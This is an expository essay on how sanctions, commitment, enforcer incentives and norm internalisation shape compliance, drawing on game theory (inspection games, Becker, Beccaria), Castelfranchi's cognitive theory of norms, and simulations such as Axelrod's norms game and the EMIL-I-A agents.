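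Tsebelis denies that letting the police move first changes anything. If they choose an inspection rate above the equilibrium one, he argues, the public stops violating, and the police then want to inspect less. But this assumes that the police can revise the rate once they see its effect, in which case they never committed to it. The disagreement is about whether enforcers can bind themselves, which presumably varies. A police chief with a shrinking budget will find it hard to keep paying for patrols that catch nobody, but a designer who writes the inspection rate into a program may be able to commit to it fairly easily, provided that the agents can verify what the program does.

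Commitment also has drawbacks, which *Commitment versus Flexibility* illustrates with an agency that investigates pollution. If the agency commits to strict, uniform enforcement, it deters polluters but enforces more than is worthwhile. It could instead decide how hard to investigate after seeing how large the spill is, but a polluter would then choose how much to pollute with that response in mind.

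Deterrence also depends on the enforcer wanting compliance, as it did in the payoffs above. Suppose instead that the enforcer lives off fines, so that a catch brings in 20 and a missed violation costs it nothing. Without commitment, the equilibrium is the same as before, with both rates at 0.25. But if this enforcer can commit to an inspection rate, it does better at 24 percent than at 26. At 26 percent the agent would comply, and the enforcer would spend 1.3 per encounter and collect no fines. At 24 percent the agent gains 0.4 on average from violating, so it violates every time, and the enforcer earns 3.6 per encounter. The norm then fails even though the agent dislikes the sanction, the sanction is four times the gain from violating, and the enforcer keeps its commitment.

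### Who makes the enforcer act

Somebody might therefore have to regulate the enforcer, but a higher authority can also stop a sanction, as in Boella and van der Torre's Example 6.

A user wants to download a file. The local authority that controls the file forbids the download and attaches a sanction to the ban. But a global authority has ordered the local authority to give this user access, and will count the local authority as a violator if it treats the download as a violation. The local authority wants to enforce its ban, but it wants even more to avoid being a violator, so it would do nothing if the user downloaded the file. The user foresees this and downloads it.

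In Boella and van der Torre's example, the user wants the file more than they want to avoid the sanction, but downloading it would be the better choice even if the ranking were reversed. No sanction follows the download, so downloading fulfils both desires, whereas not downloading avoids the sanction but leaves the user without the file. All six clauses of the definition hold, including the local authority's goal of punishing violations, yet the user has no reason to obey.

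The user's ranking matters again once the local authority would actually impose the sanction. In a variant of the example, the local authority fears that the user will damage its system, so it defies the global authority and punishes the user. A user who foresees this and cares most about avoiding the sanction leaves the file alone.

Calling Example 6 a failure of enforcement would be a little unfair, since the global authority wanted the user to have the file. The local norm is ineffective because the global norm is effective. But the mechanism doesn't require the higher authority to have good intentions. A corrupt minister who protects a friend from the tax office would produce the same result.

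The global authority also needs a reason to act, but in Boella and van der Torre's model no authority stands above it. It doesn't have to consider how anyone will react, so its actions depend only on the motives the modeller has given it.

*Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) describes a problem that designers of open systems face. A designer can add a norm that obliges certain agents to punish violations, but those agents can violate that norm too. A further norm could require others to punish them, and so on without end, so the designer has to stop somewhere and leave some violations unpunished.

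Yet owners will hesitate to send their agents into a system where no punishment is certain. Fornara and Colombetti therefore have the system itself carry out the most important sanctions. It acts as a special agent that only follows its specification, which they call heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous. In one of their examples, a Dutch auction, the auctioneer has to keep lowering the price until somebody accepts. If the auctioneer fails to lower it in time, the system may announce the new price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer also has to pay a fine to clear the violation. The system has to check whether the auctioneer pays the fine, but it can reduce the auctioneer's reputation without the auctioneer's cooperation.

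Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *Ruling the Blocks World*, reach a similar conclusion with a small game. An agent chooses whether to violate a norm, and an enforcer then chooses whether to punish or reward it. If the enforcer receives 1 for responding correctly and 0 otherwise, it always responds correctly, so the agent complies. But somebody has to supply the enforcer's payoff, so the original problem recurs one level up. The regress ends only if agents can't break the last set of norms, or if the sanctions for breaking them follow automatically.

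Grossi and colleagues also report an alternative from Boella and van der Torre's work, in which enforcers control one another. This requires no highest authority, but it works only if the enforcers don't collude. It resembles what simulation researchers call a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish.

### Norms that everyone would benefit from

Many groups have no separate enforcer, so whether a norm survives depends on what the members do to each other. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) model the decision each member faces before joining a system, which is whether to comply with its norms. Each agent ranks its goals and values a system by the highest-ranked goal that the system guarantees.

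In the running example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. Whoever holds it can keep it or pass it on. Each agent has several goals, ranging from it being possible to get the resource at some point to always having it. Without any norm, the only goal each agent can be sure of achieving is that getting the resource always remains possible.

Now introduce a norm that whoever has the resource must pass it on. If both agents comply, each is sure to get the resource again and again, which is its sixth goal. If only one complies, the other reaches its seventh goal, because it keeps getting the resource and can also hold on to it for good if it likes. The agent that complies alone is no better off than before. Counting the steps each agent gains on its list produces this game:

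| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not comply | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer having the norm to not having it, but each does better by breaking it while the other complies, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium. Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if universal compliance is an equilibrium, and argue that other norms are unlikely to succeed. Checking whether a given norm has this property is fairly quick. Finding out whether a system has any such norm is NP-complete, even with two agents, so no known method stays fast as the system grows.

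Because the model contains no sanctions, it can help show where they are needed. If universal compliance is already an equilibrium, as with driving on the agreed side of the road, the norm can work among agents that have no desire to avoid sanctions, because an agent gains nothing by breaking it alone. The resource norm, by contrast, would need a sanction that left a lone violator worse off than it would be at its sixth goal. A penalty too slight to outweigh the difference between the sixth and seventh goals would not be enough, even if the agents sincerely disliked it. The sanction would also have to be certain, or the agents would need a measure of how much they value each outcome, because one can't multiply a position in a ranking by a probability.

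### Agents built to punish

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, study a designer who controls only some of the agents in a system. The designer can influence the rest by programming the controlled agents to punish violators. These punishers need no incentive to punish, because they act as programmed. The regress of enforcers therefore stops with them, much as it stops with Fornara and Colombetti's heteronomous agent.

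A punishment strategy exists only if the controlled agents can act so that a violator earns less than it would have by complying, whatever the violator does in response. The controlled agents also have to meet violators often enough.

The resource game illustrates both conditions, if we treat its payoffs as amounts. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and punishers comply when they meet compliant agents but recognise violators and refuse to pass them the resource. A violator gets 0 from a punisher, whether or not the violator passes the resource on, and 3 from an ordinary compliant agent. If r is the share of punishers, a violator gets 3 × (1 − r) on average, while a compliant agent gets 2. Violators therefore do worse than compliant agents once punishers make up more than a third of the population.

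The share of punishers plays the same part here as the probability of detection in Becker's condition. But if the harshest punishment still left a violator with 2.5, no share of punishers would be enough to deter it, even if it disliked being punished. A violator who met only punishers would still earn more than a compliant agent.

All this assumes that the uncontrolled agents can work out how much worse off a violation would leave them. Brafman and Tennenholtz also consider agents that learn by trial and error, which a threat alone can't influence. A controlled agent then has to teach the learner by choosing moves that make the learner's experience favour the desired behaviour.

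### Why not simply raise the sanction

If a sanction fails to deter because it is too unlikely, making it harsher seems the cheapest remedy. Detection requires police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government that wants to minimise the total cost of crime should push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the punishment to compensate. He suggests this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but caught few of them.

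Cesare Beccaria had attacked that kind of justice in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He argued that a punishment, after allowing for its certainty, needs to outweigh the advantage of the crime only slightly, and that anything more is superfluous and therefore tyrannical. In the earlier example, where the gain is 10 and the probability of detection is 0.3, any sanction above about 33.3 deters the agent. A sanction of 40 is slightly more than necessary, and one of 80 is cruel, since 40 already deters the agent.

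Read strictly, this doesn't contradict Becker, because a low enough probability of being sanctioned would justify an enormous sanction. Beccaria's other arguments are stronger objections to Becker. He argues that harsh punishments drive people to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first, like the passenger who hits the ticket inspector. He also argues that extreme punishments lead to impunity, because the people who have to impose them lose the will to do so.

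If Beccaria is right about impunity, a designer can't choose the sanction and its probability independently. Suppose doubling the sanction from 40 to 80 makes judges so reluctant to convict that the probability of punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.12. The expected sanction then drops from 12 to 9.6, which is less than the gain of 10 from breaking the norm. The agent now breaks a norm it used to obey, even though it dislikes the new sanction more than the old one.

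## The argument that norms should be obeyed for reasons other than sanctions

The agents in Becker's and Tsebelis's models obey a norm only when violating it would leave them worse off. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, think such models leave out most of the ways a norm affects the people it addresses. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) argues that explaining why norms work requires explaining how they give people new goals. He also argues that people should ideally obey out of a sense of duty, and that obeying to avoid a sanction is only second best.

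The claim about duty concerns how people ought to obey, but whether the desire not to be sanctioned is enough depends on how they actually come to obey. Castelfranchi's arguments don't always distinguish the two.

### From norm to intention

Conte and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Mental Path of Norms*, treat a norm both as an impersonal command in the outside world and as something in an agent's mind. Before the command can influence what the agent does, it has to become an intention. Castelfranchi breaks this process into steps, which a train passenger might go through as follows:

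1. She recognises that there is a rule about tickets and that the train company has the authority to make it. A stranger on the platform who demands 3 euros has not created a norm.
2. She believes that the rule applies to her on this trip. If small children travel free, it doesn't apply to her three-year-old.
3. She adopts what the rule requires as a goal, so she now has the goal of holding a ticket.
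4. She considers her motives for pursuing that goal or dropping it.
5. She decides, and forms the intention to buy a ticket or to travel without one.
6. She acts. If the ticket machine swallows her money as the train pulls in, she may end up violating a norm that she meant to obey.

Sanctions matter mainly at the fourth step, where the passenger weighs the probability and severity of punishment, but also her other goals, the value she places on respecting norms, and how she would feel about breaking this one. She may also drop the goal because it conflicts with another norm she accepts, or because she cannot comply.

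A tourist who thinks her museum pass covers the metro may ride without buying a ticket even if she dreads fines, because she believes the ticket rule doesn't apply to her. A higher fine wouldn't change her behavior, but a clearer sign might.

A threat can still work on an agent that takes none of these steps. In *The Goals of Norms* (2018), Castelfranchi remarks that it is useless to make laws for animals, and better to use orders, threats or physical barriers. A dog can stay off the sofa to avoid a scolding without any idea of authority or duty. An agent can therefore do what a norm requires without recognising it as a norm, though obedience in Castelfranchi's sense may require that recognition.

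Castelfranchi also objects that sanction-based models treat all goals as the agent's own desires, which norms can only block or make unprofitable. He argues that duties come from outside and may involve things the person had never thought of doing. Hardly anybody would want to file a tax return unprompted, for example. But a penalty for late filing can also give people the goal of filing, so a new goal isn't evidence that something other than a sanction produced it.

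### Goal adoption and adhesion

The third step is a case of what Castelfranchi calls goal adoption. X adopts Y's goal p when X believes that Y has this goal and comes to have it because of that belief. In slightly simplified notation,

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

where R-Goal means that x holds the goal p only relative to the belief that y has it. If Y stops wanting p, X loses the reason to pursue it. Castelfranchi concedes that the formula also covers imitation, such as wanting soup because a friend has ordered soup. He suggests that a better version would make it X's goal that Y obtain p.

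People adopt one another's goals for different reasons. Some do it altruistically, though Castelfranchi thinks this is rare. A baker adopts a customer's goal of having bread because the customer pays, so the baker could gain by cheating. Two people carrying a piano upstairs adopt each other's goals because they want the same result, so neither gains by letting go. A passenger who buys a ticket only to avoid a fine is like the baker and has a reason to look for ways around the rule.

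Adhesion is a stronger form of adoption, in which X adopts the goal partly because Y wants X to adopt it. Obeying someone requires adhesion, but helping them doesn't, since one can help people who would rather be left alone. With a norm, the authority addresses its request to a class of people, such as all passengers, and each member has to work out that they belong to it.

A passenger who adopts the general goal that all passengers should hold tickets is disappointed when others travel without one, and may reproach them. She then does some of the inspector's work unpaid, which offers another way out of the regress of enforcers.

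Castelfranchi uses a seat on a bus to illustrate why motives matter. A pregnant woman believes that she has a right to another passenger's seat, although no official rule gives her one. He doesn't acknowledge that right if he gets off because the bus has reached his stop, or if he gives up the seat out of pity, because somebody threatens him, or because she offers him 2 dollars. She wants him to stand up because he agrees that the seat is hers by right. His motive also affects what they owe each other afterwards. If he acts out of pity, she owes him gratitude, but if she has a right to the seat, she owes him nothing and he would wrong her by keeping it.

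She gets to sit down in every version, however, so the example doesn't show that fear makes a norm less effective at producing the behaviour. Fear is less effective when different people claim the seat, because a man who stands up only when threatened will give his seat to strong people but not to frail people, who need it more.

### Testing the case against sanctions

Castelfranchi has several arguments against reducing norms to sanctions, and they need separate tests because some concern ideals and others concern facts.

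He calls obedience from fear "sub-ideal", because those who issue a norm provide sanctions only for cases where it has already failed, and ideally people would obey because they recognise the authority. This seems to describe parents better than train companies, which may be quite content with passengers who pay out of fear. In any case, an account of why people should obey doesn't establish why they do. And although sanctions come only after violations, the threat of a sanction can work without anyone carrying it out. In the inspection game, if the enforcer commits to inspecting often enough, the agent complies only to avoid the fine, so the enforcer never has to impose it.

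Castelfranchi makes the empirical argument that outside surveillance cannot compete with internal control, because people can hardly hide from themselves and are certain to be punished by their own conscience. This could matter under Becker's condition, by which an agent that gains 10 from a violation and faces an expected sanction of 8 will violate. If the agent also feels guilt equivalent to a loss of 3, whether or not anyone finds out, the total expected loss is 11 and the agent complies.

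But even certain guilt can be too mild to deter people. Without the external sanction, guilt of 3 would not stop anybody from taking a gain of 10, and people can often avoid the guilt by finding an excuse. Castelfranchi also considers it sub-ideal to obey in order to avoid *internal* sanctions, so the guilt that makes self-monitoring so reliable is different from the sense of duty he recommends.

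Castelfranchi also argues that punishment works mainly as a message to violators that others have seen what they did and disapprove, and that their reputation is in danger. He finds it paradoxical that we use punishment to teach people to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011) build on a similar idea when they distinguish punishment from sanction, seeking ways to secure compliance that are more stable and use fewer resources. Related work defines punishment as only harming the violator, while a sanction also conveys that the act violated a norm.

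Experiments can test whether the message has an effect of its own, but they have to separate disapproval from detection. "We disapprove of this" appeals to the violator's values or wish for approval, while "we saw you" also raises the probability of being caught next time, which is ordinary deterrence. Disapproval also works only if the recipient cares about it. The owner who makes a driverless car speed to show that the law doesn't apply to the rich might welcome the disapproval.

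Castelfranchi argues that people who control themselves save society the work of watching and punishing them. Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2010), in *Internalizing Norms*, likewise describe internalisation as more reliable than social control and less demanding of resources. This is plausible when nearly everyone has internalised a norm, but judging by the inspection game, internalisation may save little work before then.

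In that game, the agent violates 25 percent of the time, and below that rate the enforcer does better not to inspect. Suppose half the agents internalise the norm and never violate it, and the enforcer can't tell which half. If the selfish agents still violated a quarter of the time, the overall violation rate would be 12.5 percent, so the enforcer would inspect less and the selfish agents would violate more. In the new equilibrium, they violate half the time, the overall rate is 25 percent again, and the enforcer inspects as often as before. Internalisation reduces violations only once more than three-quarters of the agents have internalised the norm. The enforcer then stops inspecting, and all the selfish agents violate.

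This calculation counts only internalisers' own compliance. If they also watch others, as Castelfranchi expects, their reports could make inspections cheaper, which reduces violations in this game. The argument from cost may therefore depend more on how internalisers respond to other people's violations than on their own compliance. The calculation also leaves out the effort of getting people to internalise a norm, which can take parents and teachers years.

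### Three motives in one case

The word "internalisation" has several meanings. In *Sanctioning Strategies and Internalization*, Ziegler quotes the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who wrote of people treating conformity as good relatively independently of any advantage, such as avoiding negative sanctions. His description covers both respect for rules and intrinsic motivation, which can lead to different behaviour.

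Suppose Marta plays the trumpet in a block of flats where the rules forbid music after ten at night, with a fine of 50 euros. She stops at ten every evening. Her neighbours can't tell why, but they could find out by changing the rules.

| Marta's only motive for stopping | The fine ends but the rule remains | The rule and the fine end | The rule and the fine start at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fears the fine | Plays on | Plays on | Stops at nine |
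| She respects rules | Stops at ten | Plays on | Stops at nine |
| She values quiet after ten | Stops at ten | Stops at ten | Stops at ten |

Internalisation would take Marta from the first row to either of the others. She might begin by fearing the fine and come to respect the rule or value the quiet. If she valued the quiet from the start, she is intrinsically motivated but hasn't internalised anything from the rule.

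Castelfranchi calls his ideal "intrinsic motivation", but he describes something closer to respect for rules. In *The Goals of Norms* he gives the example of a driver who has to wear a seat belt even if she disagrees with the requirement. He thinks a strict education in norms teaches this attitude. A mother who says only "it is not allowed, and that's all" is teaching her child to obey, whereas one who explains what will happen if he does something is teaching him to understand consequences.

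Castelfranchi includes "because otherwise I'll hit you" among the answers that teach a child to obey without reasons. A sanction can therefore be part of how a person came to respect a rule, even if it no longer influences what the person does. Even if adults comply without fear, sanctions may have been necessary when they were children.

### Degrees of internalisation and their costs

Conte and colleagues define internalisation as a mental process that takes social norms as input and produces new goals. The process is progressive and can reach different depths, which affect how robust compliance is. Later work on the same model distinguishes three levels.

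At the shallowest level, a person still thinks of the norm as a norm, but complies with it as an end in itself. The only enforcement she needs is her own guilt or pride. At the next level, the goal has become hers regardless of the norm. For example, someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons may come to dislike the taste, and would then avoid meat even if she changed her mind about the ethics. At the deepest level, she complies automatically, like a driver who brakes at a red light without thinking.

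Repeated calculation can also turn compliance into a habit. A passenger who has compared the fare with the fine a hundred times, and bought a ticket each time, may stop comparing them. The desire not to be sanctioned would then have produced compliance that continues when inspections become rare, even though the passenger neither respects the rule nor values paying. How long this lasts presumably depends on whether anything prompts the passenger to think about it again.

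Conte and colleagues want their model to let agents rethink norms they usually follow automatically, which they call flexible conformity. In Castelfranchi's example, a driver has stopped automatically at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. The driver then considers the rule consciously and decides to break it. Other norms seldom become automatic. Paying taxes, for instance, always takes some reflection.

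Without this flexibility, people may keep following a norm after it has become harmful. Suppose a hospital forbids nurses to question a surgeon during an operation, then withdraws the rule after discovering that their silence leads to mistakes. A nurse who kept quiet out of fear can speak up once she believes nobody will punish her, and one who respected the rule can do so once she knows it has been withdrawn. But a nurse who has come to feel that silence is proper, or who keeps quiet out of habit, may stay silent for years and disapprove of colleagues who speak up.

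Castelfranchi acknowledges a related problem he calls alienation, in which people obey rules without understanding their purpose. A child brushes his teeth to please his mother and knows nothing about decay, and citizens often obey a government in the same way. Castelfranchi thinks this is partly unavoidable, because no individual can judge every collective decision, but he admits that the rules may serve the legislators or one class rather than the common good. People who obey from fear may not understand a rule's purpose either, but they have less reason to defend a bad rule and will probably stop obeying it sooner when enforcement weakens.

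### Newcomers to an open system

Boella and Lesmo's view that norms are useless without sanctions is more persuasive for open systems than for families. Parents have years to teach a child, but the designer of an online market has to deal with whatever software arrives. Castelfranchi's own list of possible agents includes some that care about approval, some with internal values, and some that respond only to legal and economic sanctions. The designer cannot appeal to a sense of duty in agents of the last kind.

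Some social scientists go further and define norms as behavioural rules backed by sanctions. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak do so in *The Evolution of Norms*, and they report a result that confirms the intuition that rules without sanctions are unimportant. Their definition can't settle the dispute with Castelfranchi, because it only means that rules people follow without sanctions must be called something else. Their result challenges him more seriously, but it concerns whether sanctions are necessary, not whether they are enough.

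Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno take a position between these views in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (AISB, 2005). They hold that authority isn't effective without penalties or incentives, but that a designer can never take compliance for granted. They think models based only on gains and losses, or on the probability of being caught, are too narrow to cover all the ways agents respond to norms.

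Their agents have goals, and motivations that determine how important each goal is. An agent adopts a norm if the norm is addressed to it, it hasn't already adopted the norm, it recognises the issuing authority, and it has reasons to stay in the society. It has such reasons as long as it can still achieve its important goals there, even if its duties interfere with some other goals. This suggests that a designer can make membership valuable as well as punish violations. Expulsion then also becomes a sanction that newcomers have a reason to avoid.

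Adopting a norm doesn't commit the agent to complying with it. López y López and colleagues treat compliance as a separate decision, for which agents can use different strategies. Under the one they call pressured, an agent complies only if the punishment threatens its goals. Suppose that an online market requires sellers' agents to publish their delivery times. A pressured agent decides as follows:

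- If publishing hinders none of its goals and the punishment would hinder at least one, it publishes.
- If neither publishing nor the punishment would hinder any of its goals, it doesn't publish.
- If publishing hinders some of its goals but the punishment would hinder more important ones, it publishes.
- If the goals that publishing hinders are at least as important as those the punishment would hinder, it doesn't publish.

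When publishing conflicts with the agent's goals, the outcome depends on which is more important, much as it depends on the ranking of motives in Boella and van der Torre's model. This holds even though López y López and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that punishment always follows a violation.

A pressured agent may ignore a norm even when following it would not hinder the agent's goals. Suppose a norm requires agents to publish their delivery times, and the punishment for breaking it is a ban from an auction. A pressured agent that never uses the auction has no reason to publish its times, whereas a respectful agent would publish them anyway. The designer could choose a different punishment, but would have to know the agent's goals, which its owner has good reason to keep secret.

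## Simulated societies of programmed and learning agents

One can work out on paper that an agent that never uses an auction can ignore the threat of a ban from it. Predicting what a whole population of agents will do over thousands of encounters is much harder, especially if they also have to punish each other. Researchers therefore write the agents as programs, let them interact and count how often they comply with the norms.

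Such a simulation can show that a mechanism works under its programmed assumptions, but not that people or other programs fit those assumptions. In several of the simulations below, a single assumption produces most of the result.

### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a group of 20 agents with no police, where any agent could punish any other. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the program and ran it for far longer than 1986 computers allowed.

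In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. The chance that any given agent will see the defection varies randomly with each opportunity, and the agent deciding whether to defect knows it in advance. Any agent that sees a defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2.

An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, its boldness and its vengefulness. It defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of detection, and it punishes the defections it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After four rounds, agents with scores well above the average leave two copies, agents with scores well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the copies.

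Penalties lower these agents' scores, and agents with low scores leave fewer copies. Over the generations, the population therefore changes as if its members disliked penalties, although they have no desires, even in the loose sense that Boella and van der Torre's agents do.

The penalties are easily large enough to deter. A defector loses an average of 171SV points (19 × S × V × 9) to punishment, where S is the chance of detection and V is the average vengefulness of the others. Even if the others punish only one in seven of the defections they see, defecting is a net loss unless S is below about 12 percent. By Becker's condition, this norm should hold.

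The norm usually doesn't last, because an agent that punishes loses 2 points and gains nothing. Agents that leave the punishing to others score higher, so vengefulness declines, and once hardly anyone punishes, the boldest agents do best. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations, got three different outcomes, and concluded that the norm would eventually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed. They also proved that in a simplified mathematical version, the only stable state is one in which every agent is as bold as possible and nobody punishes.

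By the end of a run, nobody is left to impose a penalty, even though one would hurt an agent just as much as it would have at the beginning.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, which lets agents punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. The target again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Each agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment, and leniency is as likely to be noticed as the original defection. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs.

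Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations in almost all of their 1,000 runs. But when they let the runs continue towards a million generations, the norm usually collapsed.

This happens because a metanorm works badly when there is little to punish. An agent that lets a defection pass avoids losing 2 points but loses an average of 18 × S × V × 9, or 162SV, points. If everybody is fully vengeful, an agent therefore does better by being lenient whenever S is below about 1.2 percent. While the norm is working well, the few defections that still occur are the ones that hardly anyone can see, so hardly anyone notices who fails to punish them. Lenient agents begin to score higher, and vengefulness falls. Leniency then becomes advantageous in more and more cases, until boldness does too. If defections stop altogether, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and can drift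 downwards by chance. In Tsebelis's model, the police stop patrolling for much the same reason.

The short-term success also depended on extreme payoffs. In one round an agent can gain 3 points by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo found this unrealistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues who let the lateness pass. When they divided both of the metanorm's payoffs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed that way. The norm also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, or with some equally reasonable ways of choosing which agents leave copies, such as repeatedly drawing two agents at random and copying the higher scorer.

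Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, the opposite of what one would expect from considering only what a single agent fears. With more to gain, agents take slightly bigger risks, so the others see more defections and notice more of the agents that leave defections unpunished. Punishing therefore remains worthwhile.

Galan and Izquierdo add that all this requires a strong link between the two kinds of vengefulness. If agents could be harsh towards defectors but easygoing towards those who let defectors off, agents that obeyed the norm without taking on the burden of enforcing it would probably win out. Grossi and colleagues' regress of enforcers therefore stops after one step only because the program combines the two traits into one.

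### Agents that register how much a norm matters

In Axelrod's game, a penalty affects only the score. The cognitive scientists who developed the theory of internalisation think that people who see a penalty also learn from it that a norm exists and that others care about it. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, built this idea into an agent called EMIL-I-A (EMIL Internalizer Agent).

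The agent estimates a norm's salience, meaning how active and important the norm seems in its group. The estimate lies between 0 and 1, and the agent updates it after each encounter by adding up weighted cues and scaling the total.

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent violates the norm | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| Another agent's violation goes unpunished | −0.66 |
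| Somebody imposes a penalty without comment | +0.33 |
| Somebody imposes a penalty and says which norm it is for | +0.99 |
| Somebody states the norm | +0.99 |

Penalties and messages count only if they come from agents that comply themselves, so hypocrites have no influence.

The simulation had 100 agents, who met in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After each game, an agent could give up 1 unit to take 4 from a partner who had defected. Ten agents were educators, who knew the norm of cooperation from the start and told others about it. The other 90 were a mixture of internalisers and strategic agents. The strategic agents simply chose whatever had earned them the most in the past.

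An internaliser starts out as a calculating agent. It estimates the probability of punishment from what it sees around it, and violates the norm if that probability is 30 percent or lower. Once the norm's salience passes a threshold and the agent has repeated its calculation often enough, it stops calculating and complies automatically. It still tracks salience and goes back to calculating if the norm seems to be dying out.

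Andrighetto and colleagues varied the probability of punishment and averaged the results over 25 runs. In one experiment, agents could punish each other only until step 600. After that, only populations with many internalisers went on cooperating. Strategic agents started to defect once punishment declined, and agents that calculated without internalising did so when the perceived risk fell below 30 percent.

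Internalisers keep complying for a while after punishment ends because they are programmed to stop calculating, so the experiment is weak evidence that internalised norms outlast sanctions in the real world. The more interesting result is that the effect depends on the number of internalisers, which the weights may explain. An unpunished violation lowers salience by twice as much as another agent's compliance raises it. If we ignore messages and the agent's own conduct, salience falls after punishment ends whenever more than a third of the others are violating the norm. A few internalisers among many strategic agents will therefore soon stop treating the norm as in force, while a large majority can keep it salient for one another by complying.

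Populations with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments. In the inspection game, the enforcer responded to rarer violations by inspecting less, but here the experimenters fixed the probability of punishment.

Even so, Andrighetto and colleagues don't recommend a population of only internalisers. When a norm has outlived its purpose, somebody has to start breaking it before the others notice that it no longer matters. Without a few calculating agents, everyone might go on obeying, like the nurses who stay silent after the hospital withdrew its rule.

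### Penalties with and without a message

The table gives a penalty with an explanation three times the weight of one without. In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, Villatoro and colleagues examined the effects of this difference by comparing unexplained penalties (which they call "punishment") with explained ones ("sanction").

Their agents also play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets nothing. An agent cooperates with a probability that depends on two drives. The first is self-interested, and changes after every round:

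SID(t) = SID(t − 1) + O × (R(t) − R(t − 1)) / (Rmax − Rmin)

Here R(t) is the agent's latest payoff, Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and O is +1 if the agent has just cooperated and −1 if it has just defected. An agent that defects becomes less inclined to cooperate if it does better than last time, and more inclined to cooperate if it receives a heavy penalty.

The second drive is normative. It has no effect until the agent recognises the norm, which requires hearing two messages and observing ten actions that follow or defend it. After that, the drive grows with the norm's salience. Unlike Boella and van der Torre's agents, which rank their motives, these agents combine them, so a salient norm can make up for a penalty too small to secure compliance by itself.

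A penalty of 5 produced cooperation with or without a message, while a penalty of 3 did so only with one. Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction*, report the same pattern in a similar simulation of 100 agents, in which each agent started with a 50 percent probability of punishing a defector. Defecting against a cooperator yields 2 more than cooperating. At that starting probability, a penalty of 3 lowers the defector's payoff by 1.5 on average and a penalty of 5 lowers it by 2.5, so only the larger penalty outweighs the gain from defecting, as Becker's condition requires. This may be why the smaller penalty failed without a message explaining it, though the probability of punishment changed during the simulation.

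The message worked only if some agents already held the norm at the start. Ten were enough in the simulation by Villatoro and colleagues, but the one by Andrighetto and Villatoro needed at least 70 out of 100. The two programs are nearly the same, so such a large difference suggests that neither number is very reliable.

The savings differ just as much. In the first simulation, silent penalties cost the society an average of 24.4 units per step and penalties with messages cost 7.9, a saving of about two thirds. (Villatoro and colleagues report a saving of 32 percent, which seems to be the share that remained.) In the second, silent penalties cost 62,300 units in total and penalties with messages cost 51,515, a saving of 17 percent.

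Andrighetto and Villatoro then abolished all penalties at step 600. Agents that had received explained penalties kept complying for longer than agents that had received only unexplained ones. Villatoro and colleagues instead added new free riders at step 5,000. Cooperation survived up to 200 of them in the population that explained its penalties, but 100 were enough to end it in the population that did not.

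In that experiment the agents also adjusted the size of the penalty, raising it by 0.1 when defections increased and lowering it when defections became rare. This reduced the resources that both kinds of enforcement required. With silent penalties, however, it produced a cycle. Defectors stopped because the penalty was high, the others lowered it, defecting became profitable again, and the defectors resumed. Agents with a salient norm were less likely to return to defecting as soon as it became profitable.

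These results depend heavily on the weights of 0.33 and 0.99. Explained penalties raise salience more because the programmers gave them a larger weight, and salience raises cooperation because the decision rule was written that way. The researchers based the weights on psychological studies of what draws people's attention to norms, but the simulation can't confirm them. *Punish and Voice* makes a stronger case by comparing the behavior of similar agents with that of people playing the same game in a laboratory. A match makes the explanation plausible, though agents with a different decision rule might match the same data.

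A less discussed assumption in both simulations is that agents ignore their own losses from punishing when they decide whether to punish. Losses of this kind ruined the norm in Axelrod's game. Messages may well make penalties more effective, but these simulations don't show that self-interested agents would send them or impose the penalties.

### Norms that have to change

A later version of EMIL-I-A had to choose between two norms in a simulated market for computing services. Providing a service keeps an agent busy, so a purely selfish agent asks for services but never supplies any. One norm requires agents to supply a service whenever someone asks, and the other only if they can guarantee high quality.

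An agent internalises one of these norms when the norm's salience reaches the maximum and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row. It gives up the norm when the norm's salience falls to zero and the rival norm is more salient. Over 20,000 steps, the experimenters changed how many customers a service could handle and how much quality the customers wanted. The internalisers adopted the appropriate norm after each change.

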